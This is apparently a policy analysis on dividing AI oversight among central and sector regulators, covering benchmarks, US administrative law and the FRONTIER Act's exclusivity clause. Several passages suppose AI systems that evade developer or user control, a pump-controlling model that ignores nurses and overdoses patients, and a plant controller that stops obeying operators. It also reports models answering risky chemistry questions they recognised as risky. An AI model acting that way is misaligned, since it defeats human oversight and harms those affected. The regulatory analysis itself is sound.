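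CAISSI evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and has a role in the administration's framework for testing them before release. Its first benchmark with Scale AI, DualChem, came out in October and contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models often recognised that a question was risky and answered it anyway (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

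The British institute also tests the most powerful models before release, and in October the government promised it another £120 million. It found in one study that the best openly published models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (AI Security Institute).

Both institutes show that a government can pool scarce evaluators, but they have done so mostly for national security. When Scale asked where to begin, the American government chose chemistry. Even there, CAISI needed a company to help build the test and chemists to write and review the questions. Scale says it could do the same for any field the government cares about, though it has an interest in selling more tests. A lending test would need fair-lending examiners in place of the chemists, and they are also scarce. If a central body hired them away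 from the bank regulators, those regulators would be short of examiners.

### Dangers that belong to no sector

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made this argument early, in *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024). Companies such as NVIDIA and IBM wanted airline regulators to oversee AI in aviation, medical regulators to oversee it in medicine, and so on. The group replied that this would miss misuse that spans many fields, unusually rapid progress, and "rogue systems that evade control". It proposed a central regulator whose requirements would become stricter as models became more capable.

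Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is the clearest example. A housing or medicines agency would have no reason to test for it. On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair.

This seems to be the best of the four arguments for a central body, because no existing agency would lose expertise. But it justifies central authority only over those dangers, and gives a central body no better claim to decide whether a lender's refusals were lawful. Sector regulators would also have work to do if control of an AI system failed, since they oversee the hospitals, banks and power companies the system could damage. In line with this, the British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen duties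 on essential services such as health, energy and water, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours.

### Who checks the evaluator

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), Relins and Birks of the University of Leeds argue that police forces should stop using general-purpose models operationally until there is enough evidence about how the models behave in police work. An independent body would gather that evidence, decide which uses to permit, and suspend permission if a developer changed the model. Individual forces cannot do this because they lack the experts and want the promised savings too much to judge fairly.

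The body they propose would cover only policing. It would be central relative to the dozens of British police forces, but within the government as a whole it would be closer to a sector regulator. They argue that findings about a general-purpose model in one setting carry over poorly to the next, which counts against relying on a single evaluator for every field.

Relins and Birks also warn that a body with most of the expertise may become the only one able to judge its own evaluations. They propose that it publish its methods, findings and reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to examine them. They also insist that it be independent of the government that has promised savings from AI.

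CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials will move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more money and influence.

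Scale kept DualChem's questions private because models learn widely distributed tests and then score better than they should. An evaluator could publish its methods and results and let outside researchers inspect the questions in confidence, but the public would still have to take part of the work on trust.

A sector regulator that runs its own tests adds a useful check, even if it finds fewer faults than a central evaluator. For example, a central evaluator might find a particular fault 80% of the time, while each of four sector regulators finds it only 40% of the time. If the four work independently, they all miss it 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 13% of the time, compared with 20% for the central evaluator. If the central evaluator also tests independently, the fault escapes everyone less than 3% of the time. Most of this benefit would disappear if the regulators all relied on the same test results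 from the developer.

### What a test of the model leaves out

Relins and Birks go too far in claiming that nobody can measure the accuracy of a general-purpose model because its possible outputs are unlimited. The Mount Sinai doctors were able to measure how well a chatbot judged urgency because they fixed the task and agreed on the right answers. The objection does apply to a test that isn't designed for a particular use.

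Suppose a central evaluator finds that the model misreads 5% of Spanish documents. With invented numbers, the same 5% could mean the following for the four deployers:

| Deployer | Spanish documents a month | Misread | What happens next | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage lender | 400 | 20 | All 20 lead to refusals, but a loan officer corrects 15 | Five people wrongly lose a loan |
| Tenant-screening firm | 2,000 | 100 | Nobody checks, and 30 scores fall below the landlord's minimum | 30 people lose a flat |
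| Hospital group | 1,000 | 50 | One message in 100 is an emergency | One misread emergency every two months |
| Environmental consultancy | 40 | 2 | The permitting agency reads only the summary | None, unless one of the two explained how the stream shrinks in August |

The evaluator could not work out the last two columns from the model, because they depend on who sends the documents and on what people do with the answer. Even the 5% might be wrong for the lender, because its applicants send photographs of crumpled payslips and the evaluator used clean copies.

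But a central evaluator could run the same documents through each new version of the model. If the error rate rose from 1% to 5% in March, the evaluator could tell all four regulators that week, before any of them had enough cases to notice.

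## Choosing how to share authority

Even if a central evaluator spots the March fault within a week, someone needs the power to act on it. Legislators can assign that power in several ways, which the table lists from most to least centralized, using the mortgage lender as the example.

| Arrangement | Who may act when the lender's refusals rise |
|---|---|
| Exclusive central authority | Only the central AI body |
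| Lead agency | The bank supervisor, after consulting the central AI body |
| Shared jurisdiction | Either of them, with or without the other |
| Duty to refer | The central AI body must pass the case to the bank supervisor, and may act only if the supervisor does not |
| Central technical office | Only the bank supervisor, using the office's tests |

### Overlaps and gaps

Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, classifies ways of assigning authority by whether one agency or several hold a power, and by whether the agencies together cover the whole field. A government can have problems with both overlap and gaps, as when two agencies can pursue a mortgage lender but perhaps none can question the developer of the AI model it uses.

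Overlap is normal in American government. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites a 2016 count in which the average law delegated power to almost three executive agencies. According to Marisam, in the *Administrative Law Review* (2011), most duplicated powers are by-products of broad wording and savings clauses, and agencies mostly avoid conflict by giving up part of their authority. Disputes break out when a change in the regulated industry unsettles boundaries that used to be clear, and a general-purpose model unsettles them for many agencies at once.

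President Obama joked in 2011 that one department handled salmon in fresh water and another in salt water. Merging agencies is the obvious remedy for such divisions, but Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that mergers can create as many problems as they solve, and that congressional committees will fight to keep the agencies they oversee. They would rather improve how agencies work together. Biber (2012), replying to them, expects that legislators will always be looking for a balance between combining decisions and keeping them separate.

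### One body in charge

Exclusive central authority gives developers a single regulator and one set of rules that no other agency can contradict, and the public knows whom to blame.

The main danger in transferring authority to a central AI body is that it would neglect some of its new duties. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) argues that an agency with several goals tends to do badly on any goal that is hard to measure and gets in the way of its main one. Some observers have accused the Forest Service, for instance, of favouring timber over its other duties. A central AI body would probably measure its success by tests for weapons and hacking, where it can report a score. Unfair rental refusals are harder to count, and looking for them would take up the same scarce evaluators. The neglect would show in the case numbers if, for example, housing cases fell by half in the two years after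 the body took over HUD's authority while complaints held steady.

Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, proposed a gentler form of centralisation in *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, first published in 1993. He wanted a small, prestigious and politically insulated group of civil servants to set priorities across agencies. He complained that agencies dealing with cancer risks and other health threats pursued single risks too far, chose their targets almost at random and used inconsistent standards. One of his examples, repeated in a review of the book, was a sewage rule meant to save one life every five years that would have caused two extra cancer deaths a year by encouraging incineration.

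Such a group could usefully decide whether the government's next 20 evaluators should review hospital messages or loan files. Its comparisons would be less reliable for AI in general than for Breyer's subject, where harms can be compared by counting deaths, because there is no common unit for weighing unlawful rental refusals against missed heart attacks. The group would also depend on the sector regulators for its facts, so it could rank only the harms they had already found.

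### Consulting a lead agency

Under a lead-agency arrangement, the sector regulator keeps its power but must consult another agency before using it. Freeman and Rossi list several degrees of obligation. An agency may have to ask for comments, reply to them publicly, follow the other agency's view by default, or get its agreement.

Biber distinguishes an agency that lobbies another from one that regulates it. The EPA lobbies when it comments on other agencies' impact statements. The Fish and Wildlife Service comes close to regulating, because other agencies must consult it on whether a project would drive an endangered species to extinction, and private groups can sue to enforce the result. Regulating another agency works better against neglect than lobbying it, but brings delay and litigation.

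Requiring one agency to get another's agreement gives the second agency a veto. If the housing department needs a central AI office's consent before it charges the screening firm, the office has nearly the same power as under exclusive authority, but less responsibility for the result. White House review of draft rules can work this way. The failure is hard for outsiders to see because the cases never start. They would need to know how many proposals the sector regulator sent, how long each waited and how many it withdrew.

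The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that reorganised American financial regulation after the banking crisis, contains a milder version. A council of financial regulators may recommend stricter standards for a risky activity, and the agency in charge must adopt them or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. Gersen suspects that agencies will seldom refuse. For AI, a similar rule would let technical experts recommend standards while the regulator that knows the field makes the final decision and explains any refusal in writing.

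### Two agencies, one harm

Shared jurisdiction insures against one agency's failure. Freeman and Rossi give the example of offshore drilling, where a Coast Guard inspection might find a fault in a rig even if the agency responsible for drilling neglected its safety rules.

An example with invented probabilities illustrates how much having both a sector regulator and a central body could improve detection. The sector regulator detects a given harm in its own field with probability 0.6, and the central body detects it with probability 0.2. If they work independently, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so at least one detects it 68% of the time. A second kind of fault affects four fields. Each of the four regulators has only a 0.05 chance of recognising it, while the central body has a 0.5 chance.

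| | Sector regulators alone | Central body alone | Both, independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm within one field | 60% | 20% | 68% |
| Fault across four fields | 19% | 50% | 59% |

Under these numbers, exclusive central authority is a poor choice for harms within a single field, and it does better than sector regulators working alone only if more than 56 of every 100 faults cut across fields. Shared authority does better than both in every row.

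But the regulators may not keep up their effort. Gersen explains that two agencies may each want a case brought but prefer that the other pay for it. If the sector regulator relaxes because the central body is also watching, and its chance of detection drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the two together find 1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 52% of the harms within its field, less than the 60% the sector regulator found alone. With these numbers, sharing authority increases detection only if the sector regulator's own chance stays above 0.5.

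*Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) describes a model by the political scientist Michael Ting that helps show when sharing authority is worth the risk. A second agency helps most when the first agency's aims are far from the legislature's. If the first agency already wants what the legislature wants, adding a second leads to free-riding and a worse outcome. A second agency is therefore more useful alongside a reluctant housing department than a committed one, which might do better alone.

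The 68% figure also assumes that the two bodies find harms independently. The same two probabilities, 0.6 for the sector regulator and 0.2 for the central body, are compatible with a joint figure anywhere from 60%, if the central body finds only harms that the sector regulator also finds, to 80%, if it finds only harms that the sector regulator misses. Nobody can know the true figure without comparing the two bodies' cases.

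The low end is probably more realistic, because the two bodies rely on the same tests from the developer and may take instructions from the same president. All the federal enforcers of the credit laws retreated from disparate impact within about 16 months of one executive order, so having several gave hardly more protection than having one. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs carried on, since they do not answer to the White House. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, and a second investigator would produce more of them for lenders to answer.

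Agencies can also end an overlap by agreement. Both the EPA and the Atomic Energy Commission once claimed power over radioactive emissions from nuclear plants. As Marisam recounts, the White House budget office brokered a deal that left the commission in sole charge. A public-interest group sued because people saw the EPA as the stricter regulator, but the Supreme Court's 1976 reading of the Clean Water Act upheld the division. Anyone checking whether agencies still share jurisdiction should therefore read the agreements between them as well as the statutes, and count the cases each agency has opened.

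### A duty to refer

If the EPA finds that a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and judges that another agency could reduce the risk enough under its own law, Section 9 of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires the EPA to send that agency a report and ask for a response. If the other agency declares that there is no such risk, or starts its own action in time, the EPA may not use its main powers under the Act against that risk.

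Referring a problem to the sector regulator keeps the decision with the agency that knows the setting, and it creates a written record that somebody has found a problem. Its weakness is delay. In 1984 a government study found that mice developed cancers when exposed to 625 parts per million of butadiene, a gas used to make synthetic rubber. The legal limit for workers was then 1,000. The EPA referred the matter in October 1985 to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. OSHA issued a new limit of 1 part per million eleven years later, in November 1996. In 1986 the EPA also referred glycol ethers, a group of solvents that can harm reproduction. OSHA proposed a rule in 1993 and withdrew it in 2003.

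OSHA knew more than the EPA about factories, so the referral went to the right agency. Congress amended section 9 in 2016 to require the EPA to act if the other agency neither responds nor begins work in time. An agency that begins promptly and then takes eleven years would probably still satisfy that wording. A referral duty for AI should therefore set a deadline for finishing the work.

The duty also binds the referring agency to the receiving agency's view of the law. If a central AI body found that the model misread Spanish payslips and referred the matter to the CFPB, the bureau could answer that an unintended disparity no longer violates its credit rules. Under a rule copied from section 9, the central body would have to drop the matter, even though its evidence of the fault was sound.

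### A laboratory for everyone

The butadiene study came from the National Toxicology Program, which the federal health department set up in 1978 to test chemicals for several agencies. The programme can show that a chemical causes tumours but cannot set a limit on it. This is the least centralised arrangement, in which one body does the science and others make the legal decisions.

For AI, such an office would test each new version of a model without taking authority from any sector regulator. It would send the results to the bank supervisor, HUD and the FDA, which would judge what the errors meant in their own fields.

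The office would fail if it worked mainly for the most powerful agency it serves, and the Commerce Department's testing centre already leans towards national security. A sector regulator may also have nobody who can turn a report on error rates into a legal case. Outsiders could detect both problems by checking how many requests each regulator made, how long it waited and whether it ever used a result. A legislature could set aside part of the office's budget for the sector regulators' requests, which would help HUD more than a general instruction to cooperate.

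### Biotechnology since 1986

The United States has tried dividing oversight of a new technology among existing agencies. In the 1980s companies were developing genetically engineered crops, microbes and medicines, and some critics wanted a new law. In June 1986 the White House science office published a Coordinated Framework that relied mainly on existing statutes. The FDA would oversee food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) would oversee plant pests, and the EPA would oversee pesticides and certain microbes. Where their powers overlapped, one agency would lead.

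Each agency kept its own standard and methods, and the results for public health have been good. A 2016 review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that engineered crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. This does not prove the framework worked, since the crops might have been safe under any regulator, but it counts against the claim that dividing oversight of a technology among agencies must end in disaster.

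Oversight was weak where responsibility passed from one agency to another. In 1998 the EPA allowed farmers to grow StarLink, an engineered maize, for animal feed but not for human food, because it could not rule out allergies. Nobody reliably kept the two supplies apart. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups had taco shells tested and found StarLink in them, and companies recalled about 300 products. The FDA polices pesticide residues in food, but it had not been looking for the one in StarLink. Government scientists later found no evidence that StarLink had caused the allergic reactions people reported.

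In 2008, the GAO counted six known unauthorised releases of engineered crops and found that the three agencies had no coordinated programme for monitoring crops once farmers were growing them widely. One release, of a rice variety in 2006, caused American farmers to lose export markets, and Bayer, the company responsible, later agreed to pay $750 million to settle their claims.

The old statutes also fit some products poorly. USDA's main power concerned plant pests, and early developers commonly used genetic material from plant pests. When Scotts made a herbicide-resistant grass without any such material, USDA announced in 2011 that it had no authority over the grass. The FDA treated the altered DNA of a fast-growing salmon as an animal drug and approved it in 2015. In 2020 a federal judge held that the agency had not properly considered what would happen if the fish escaped and bred in the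 wild. The FDA had authority over the fish because the altered DNA met the legal definition of a drug, not because the agency had special expertise in wild salmon.

In 2017 the National Academies warned that new kinds of biotechnology products could overwhelm regulatory agencies, and that it was unclear who was responsible for some of them. General-purpose models are likely to strain a similar division of authority sooner, because a developer can change a model in an afternoon, while a new crop takes years to develop.

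### Consumer finance since 2010

Congress took the opposite approach to consumer finance. Before 2010, seven agencies shared responsibility for it, including the Federal Reserve, the FTC and HUD. The Federal Reserve had the power to ban unfair mortgage practices from 1994 but did not adopt broad rules until July 2008, after the housing market had begun to collapse. This fits Biber's account well. Bank supervisors mainly wanted banks to stay solvent, and profitable unfair loans seemed to help with that until borrowers stopped paying.

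The Dodd-Frank Act moved most of these powers to a new body, the CFPB, which opened in July 2011. Gersen describes how Congress protected it. The bureau got its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, and the president could remove its director only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down the removal protection in 2020. The council of financial regulators could set aside a bureau rule by a two-thirds vote, but only if the rule endangered the banking or financial system. It did not do so in the bureau's first decade.

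The transfer left some authority with other agencies. HUD kept the Fair Housing Act, the FTC and the bureau can enforce some of each other's rules, and other supervisors examine banks with $10 billion or less in assets. Congress moved experienced staff from the old agencies along with their powers, which is one reason the bureau could start work within a year.

Evaluations of the bureau have mostly measured its effect on lending. *Does CFPB Oversight Crimp Credit?* (Fuster, Plosser and Vickery, 2018) compared banks above and below the $10 billion threshold for bureau supervision. Supervised banks made fewer of the government-insured mortgages that mainly serve riskier borrowers, but made up for this with other mortgages. The bureau says it has won more than $20 billion in relief for consumers. Neither the lending results nor the relief total shows whether the bureau found harms that the seven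 agencies would have missed.

The Wells Fargo case suggests that merging powers does not guarantee that regulators will detect misconduct. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the bank's employees opened perhaps 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. By early 2010, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main supervisor, knew of 700 internal complaints about abuse of the sales targets, and its own review in 2017 found that it had not followed them up properly. The Los Angeles Times exposed the practice in December 2013, and the city sued in 2015. The two federal agencies and the city fined the bank $185 million in September 2016. The two regulators may each have relied on the other, but it is just as likely that neither understood what the complaints meant.

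Congress also left the supervision of banks' soundness divided among regulators. Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argue that it should have considered more overlap there, to stop firms from choosing the weakest regulator. A firm cannot choose between two regulators if both have authority over it. Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, had switched regulators in 2007 by changing its charter.

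One agency is also easier to shut down than seven. In February 2025 the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told its staff to stop nearly all their work. The FTC and the bank supervisors still had their own powers, but none had the bureau's authority to examine large non-bank mortgage lenders. The bureau's deletion of the effects test from its credit regulation in 2026 is a weaker example of this risk, because a single agency, the Federal Reserve, already wrote that regulation before 2011.

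### Proposals for AI

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for a new agency that would license the most capable models. Christina Montgomery of IBM urged the same senators to regulate particular uses and rely on existing authorities. A month later Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" approach, in which a central technical agency would inform the sector regulators. These remain the main choices, and all three were supported by companies that would be subject to the resulting rules.

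| Proposal | Who would notice that all four customers have the same trouble with Spanish | Who would judge the screening firm's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Hub with sector spokes | The hub, if it tests in Spanish | HUD |
| New digital agency | The agency, if its law covers the developer | Either, depending on what the law leaves to HUD |
| No new body | Nobody, unless the regulators compare their cases | HUD |

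A British government paper of March 2023 proposed a version of the hub in which existing regulators would apply five common principles and a central team would watch for risks across sectors. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator to apply the principles. Because the hub relies on existing regulators, this plan needs a survey of the gaps in their jurisdiction before anybody builds the hub.

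Senator Michael Bennet's bill for a Federal Digital Platform Commission, which he updated in 2023 to cover AI, and a bill that year from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would each have created an expert agency for large technology companies. Such an agency could question the developer directly, which HUD cannot. Its staff would know a lot about online platforms but little about rental screening, so it would matter a lot whether the agency could overrule HUD. It would also take longer to build than the CFPB, which drew on seven existing agencies, because no comparable group of agencies has AI examiners to transfer. The three current bills for a regulator of advanced models in the Commerce Department avoid part of this problem by focusing on dangers that no sector regulator covers.

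Following the White House's March recommendation against a new rulemaking body would cost the least and leave expertise with the sector regulators. The recommendation repeats the choice made for biotechnology in 1986, and experience since then suggests that trouble would appear in handovers between agencies, after products are released, and in products that no existing statute fits.

A hub that could demand access from developers but had no power over other agencies would answer most of these objections. Google's proposal did not include the power to demand access, and without it a hub would learn about the March update only if the developer chose to mention it.

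## Writing the clause that displaces other agencies

A hub can demand answers from developers without having any power over HUD or the FDA. But Congress may want one body alone to make some decisions, such as whether to shut down a dangerous model, and it would then have to take power away from other agencies by statute. If the wording leaves unclear which powers they lose, federal judges will decide case by case.

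### When the statute is silent

American courts presume against implied repeal, meaning that a new statute leaves older ones in force unless Congress clearly intended otherwise. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), employees of the Bureau of Indian Affairs argued that a 1972 ban on racial discrimination in federal employment had ended the preference a 1934 law gave Native Americans for jobs at the bureau. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because judges must give effect to both statutes if the two can coexist. A court will find an implied repeal only if the statutes conflict irreconcilably, or if the later one covers the whole subject of the earlier one and Congress clearly meant it as a substitute.

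In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), one federal regime did displace another without any wording to that effect. Investors sued ten investment banks over share offerings in the late 1990s. They alleged that the banks had jointly refused to sell them popular new shares unless they paid inflated commissions or promised to buy more later at higher prices. The investors relied on antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. The Court threw out the case by seven votes to one. Justice Breyer, who had proposed the elite group of risk experts 14 years earlier, wrote that antitrust law was "clearly incompatible" with securities law in this setting, for four reasons:

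1. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had legal power over the conduct.
2. It was using that power.
3. Applying both laws risked giving the banks conflicting instructions.
4. The conduct was central to what securities law regulates.

Breyer's argument relied heavily on the SEC's expertise. Banks that sell new shares together have to cooperate, and lawful cooperation can look much like unlawful cooperation. He thought the SEC could tell them apart, and that juries around the country would make mistakes that deterred banks from lawful deals.

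*POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014) reached the opposite result. Coca-Cola sold a "Pomegranate Blueberry" drink that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice and 0.2% blueberry juice. POM, which sells pomegranate juice, sued under the Lanham Act, a 1946 statute that lets companies sue competitors over misleading descriptions. Coca-Cola replied that the FDA's labelling rules permitted the name. All eight justices who took part let the suit proceed. The Court reasoned that neither the Lanham Act nor the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act barred the suit, that the two had coexisted for almost 70 years, and that Congress had displaced some state labelling rules while leaving other federal law alone. It also found that the statutes complement each other, since the FDA protects health and competitors know more about how a label sways buyers. POM later lost before a jury.

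Suppose Congress created a central AI body without mentioning HUD or the bank regulators. If the body certified the tenant-screening firm's model as secure and HUD then charged the firm with unlawful refusals, the firm could obey both by keeping its certificate and changing its scores, so a court would probably follow *POM*. But suppose the central body, to protect privacy, forbade companies to infer anyone's race from a surname and address. Fair-lending examiners rely on that method for car loans and credit cards. A lender could not obey the privacy rule and also run the examiners' test, so the case would look more like *Credit Suisse*, and a judge with no experience examining loan files would decide whether the test could still be used.

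### What courts do with the clauses Congress writes

A savings clause is much more likely to preserve what its drafters intended if it names the statute to be preserved than if it preserves other law in general. The securities statutes in *Credit Suisse* provided that their remedies were "in addition to" any others in law, but only Justice Thomas, in dissent, thought this settled the case. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 preserved the antitrust laws by name, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Court accepted that this wording ruled out any implied immunity, although it rejected the claim on other grounds.

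A clause that grants exclusive authority can also reach further than people expect. Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) exclusive jurisdiction over futures, which are contracts to buy something later at an agreed price. In 2011 the energy regulator, FERC, fined the trader Brian Hunter $30 million for manipulating natural gas futures, which moved the price of actual gas. FERC understood gas markets well and had a 2005 statute against manipulating them. In 2013 a federal appeals court cancelled the fine because only the CFTC could punish misconduct in futures. Hunter settled with the CFTC the next year for $750,000.

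Congress wrote a better trigger into the workplace safety statute of 1970. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must withdraw only where another federal agency actually exercises its authority over the working conditions. After an explosion killed four people on a Louisiana drilling barge in 1997, the owner argued that only the Coast Guard had authority over safety on the barge. In *Chao v. Mallard Bay Drilling* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's unused power did not displace OSHA. Under a clause of this kind, the existing regulator keeps its authority when the favoured agency does nothing.

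### Two agencies, two readings

Agencies can also disagree about what their overlapping statutes mean. Under the *Chevron* rule, adopted in 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's experience may persuade them.

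The change matters less for overlaps than one might expect, because appeals courts had usually refused to defer when several agencies administered the same statute. In *Epic Systems* (2018), the Supreme Court also gave no deference to the labour board's view that its own statute limited the Federal Arbitration Act, which the board does not administer. But an agency could claim deference on the extent of its own authority. If Commerce had read a new AI statute as ending the FDA's power over a hospital chatbot, it could have asked a court to accept that reading as long as it was reasonable. Now the judge picks the best reading and gives weight to the FDA's knowledge of patients only as far as it is persuasive. The judge's ruling also lasts longer, because an agency can no longer reopen the boundary by adopting a new interpretation.

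*Loper Bright* preserved agencies' discretion over questions that Congress assigns to their judgement. Commerce would still have some discretion in deciding whether a model is dangerous, but none in deciding whether the FDA had lost its power to act on that finding.

Agencies seldom face each other in court because the president can settle their disputes first. An executive order of February 2025 also makes the president's legal views binding on all agencies. A company that objects to an agency's order is more likely to raise the conflict in court.

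### The exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, has an unusually strong displacing clause. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict such a model's development, supply to others or use inside the company if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

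The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

- give help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
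- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or its user

Such a risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending, and the bill sets no time limit. Property does not include the value of shares. The model's trouble with Spanish could keep thousands of families from getting a mortgage and still fall far outside this definition.

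Section 8(l) then makes these orders the only way for any federal agency, officer or employee, including the President, to take an action that has the "purpose or effect" of limiting a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model and is taken "in whole or in substantial part" on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Agencies keep their power to take actions that meet only one of these conditions. Without such an order, an action that meets both is unenforceable, and the targeted developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington.

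No other law counts as authority for such an action unless it expressly refers to section 8. No existing statute can refer to a section not yet enacted, so this exception would be empty at first. The drafters had a good reason to require an express reference. A 1978 surveillance statute made its procedures the "exclusive means" of wiretapping for intelligence purposes. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration bypassed them and argued that Congress had authorised this by approving military force. In 2008 Congress added a requirement that any authorisation be express. Section 8(l) has the same protection from the start, although a later Congress could still override it.

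The FRONTIER Act has no savings clause for federal agencies, though Section 9 lists the state powers that survive, including general laws, rules for companies that use AI, and laws protecting children. The position of the FDA and the bank regulators therefore depends entirely on how a judge reads the two conditions.

### Three test cases

In the bill, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to others. The hospital or bank that then uses the model is not deploying it in that sense, and each case depends partly on this distinction.

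| Agency's action | Ground | Whom it binds | Is catastrophic risk a substantial part? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA withdraws a hospital product after injuries | The product is unsafe for patients | The product's maker, occasionally the developer | No | The FDA may act |
| Bank regulator bars a model for fear of a billion-dollar cyberattack | Theft or attack on a vast scale | Banks, but the developer loses their business | Yes | Section 8(l) probably blocks it |
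| EPA restricts a plant whose AI controller has escaped its operator's control | Toxic emissions, which the controller is causing | The plant's operator | It depends on how the EPA writes the order | The EPA can probably stop the emissions, but perhaps not the model |

Suppose the hospital's triage product has given dangerous advice to 60 patients over several months. That is more than 50 people, but not in a single incident, and giving bad advice is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. The FDA would be acting because the device is unsafe. It could do so even if the developer sold the product itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Health, because limiting a developer's supply meets only half of the test.

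The answer changes if the same model controls drug pumps, ignores the nurses' commands and overdoses 60 patients in one night. Because the model evaded its user's control and there were more than 50 victims in one incident, the maker can argue that the FDA is acting on a catastrophic risk if it withdraws the product to prevent a repetition. The FDA would reply that it is acting on device safety, as it always has, and a judge might well agree, but the agency's legal position would be more secure if there had been 40 victims instead of 60.

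The bank case is harder for the regulator. An order that tells banks to stop using a model binds only the banks, but it has the effect of limiting the developer's supply to them. A fear that the model, acting without human oversight, will steal more than $1 billion clearly meets the definition. The regulator could therefore bar a model that might cost banks $900 million but not one that might cost them $1.1 billion, and could act on a danger it expects in five years but not on one it expects next week.

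Most regulators would give several reasons for the order, perhaps the developer's refusal to allow an audit, the banks' poor records of the model's decisions, and the fear of a huge theft. The bill does not define "substantial part". It also lacks the defence allowed in *Mt. Healthy* (1977), a case about a dismissed teacher, where an employer whose decision rested substantially on an unlawful reason could still win by proving that it would have decided the same way without that reason.

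The regulator's lawyers might then advise it to leave out the theft. But courts judge an agency on the reasons it gives, and the other two reasons may be too weak to justify a ban. A court could also find the stated reasons contrived, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when it rejected the Commerce Department's reason for a census question. Leaving out the theft would also remove the bank examiners' most serious concern from the public record.

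In the third case, a chemical plant uses a frontier model to run its valves, and the model stops obeying the operator while chlorine escapes towards a town. The Clean Air Act gives the EPA emergency powers when pollution endangers the public. If the agency orders the operator to stop the release by six o'clock, it is regulating a plant, and any effect on the developer is remote. If it orders the operator to disconnect the model because the model is out of control, it comes much closer to section 8(l). The agency takes a greater risk if the developer owns the plant, because the model's work there may count as internal use. Developers already run some industrial facilities, such as xAI's gas turbines.

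In all three cases the agency could ask Commerce to act. Commerce could respond quickly, since a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days, needs no technical assessment and can skip advance notice in an emergency. It could also restrict a model for a single purpose, such as moving money between banks. But the Secretary would have to consult only the department's own Under Secretary for AI Security, and nobody at Commerce would have to answer the bank regulator's request. The decision would draw on what the examiners know about payment limits and manual backups only if somebody asked them.

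### Why the sponsors want one door

The clause protects developers from having a model restricted by whichever agency is most alarmed. Section 8 requires written reasons, puts the burden of proof on the government at a hearing and makes final orders expire after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Those safeguards would be worth little if the Pentagon or the White House could restrict the same model under a vaguer law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July commentary from the Canary Institute, guesses that Congress wants to take back some control from the executive branch. The clause does not displace any existing sector regulator's expertise on weapons or on models that escape their developers' control.

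But the institution that would hold this power looks weak. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill appropriates no money for the new Under Secretary, who serves at the Secretary's pleasure. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* adds that the post is created by a single line among the definitions, although its rules are due within 180 days. Only the verification organisations that audit the largest developers (roughly five companies) must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary. The bill also provides no way for Commerce to work with the FBI or the government's cyber defenders during an attack.

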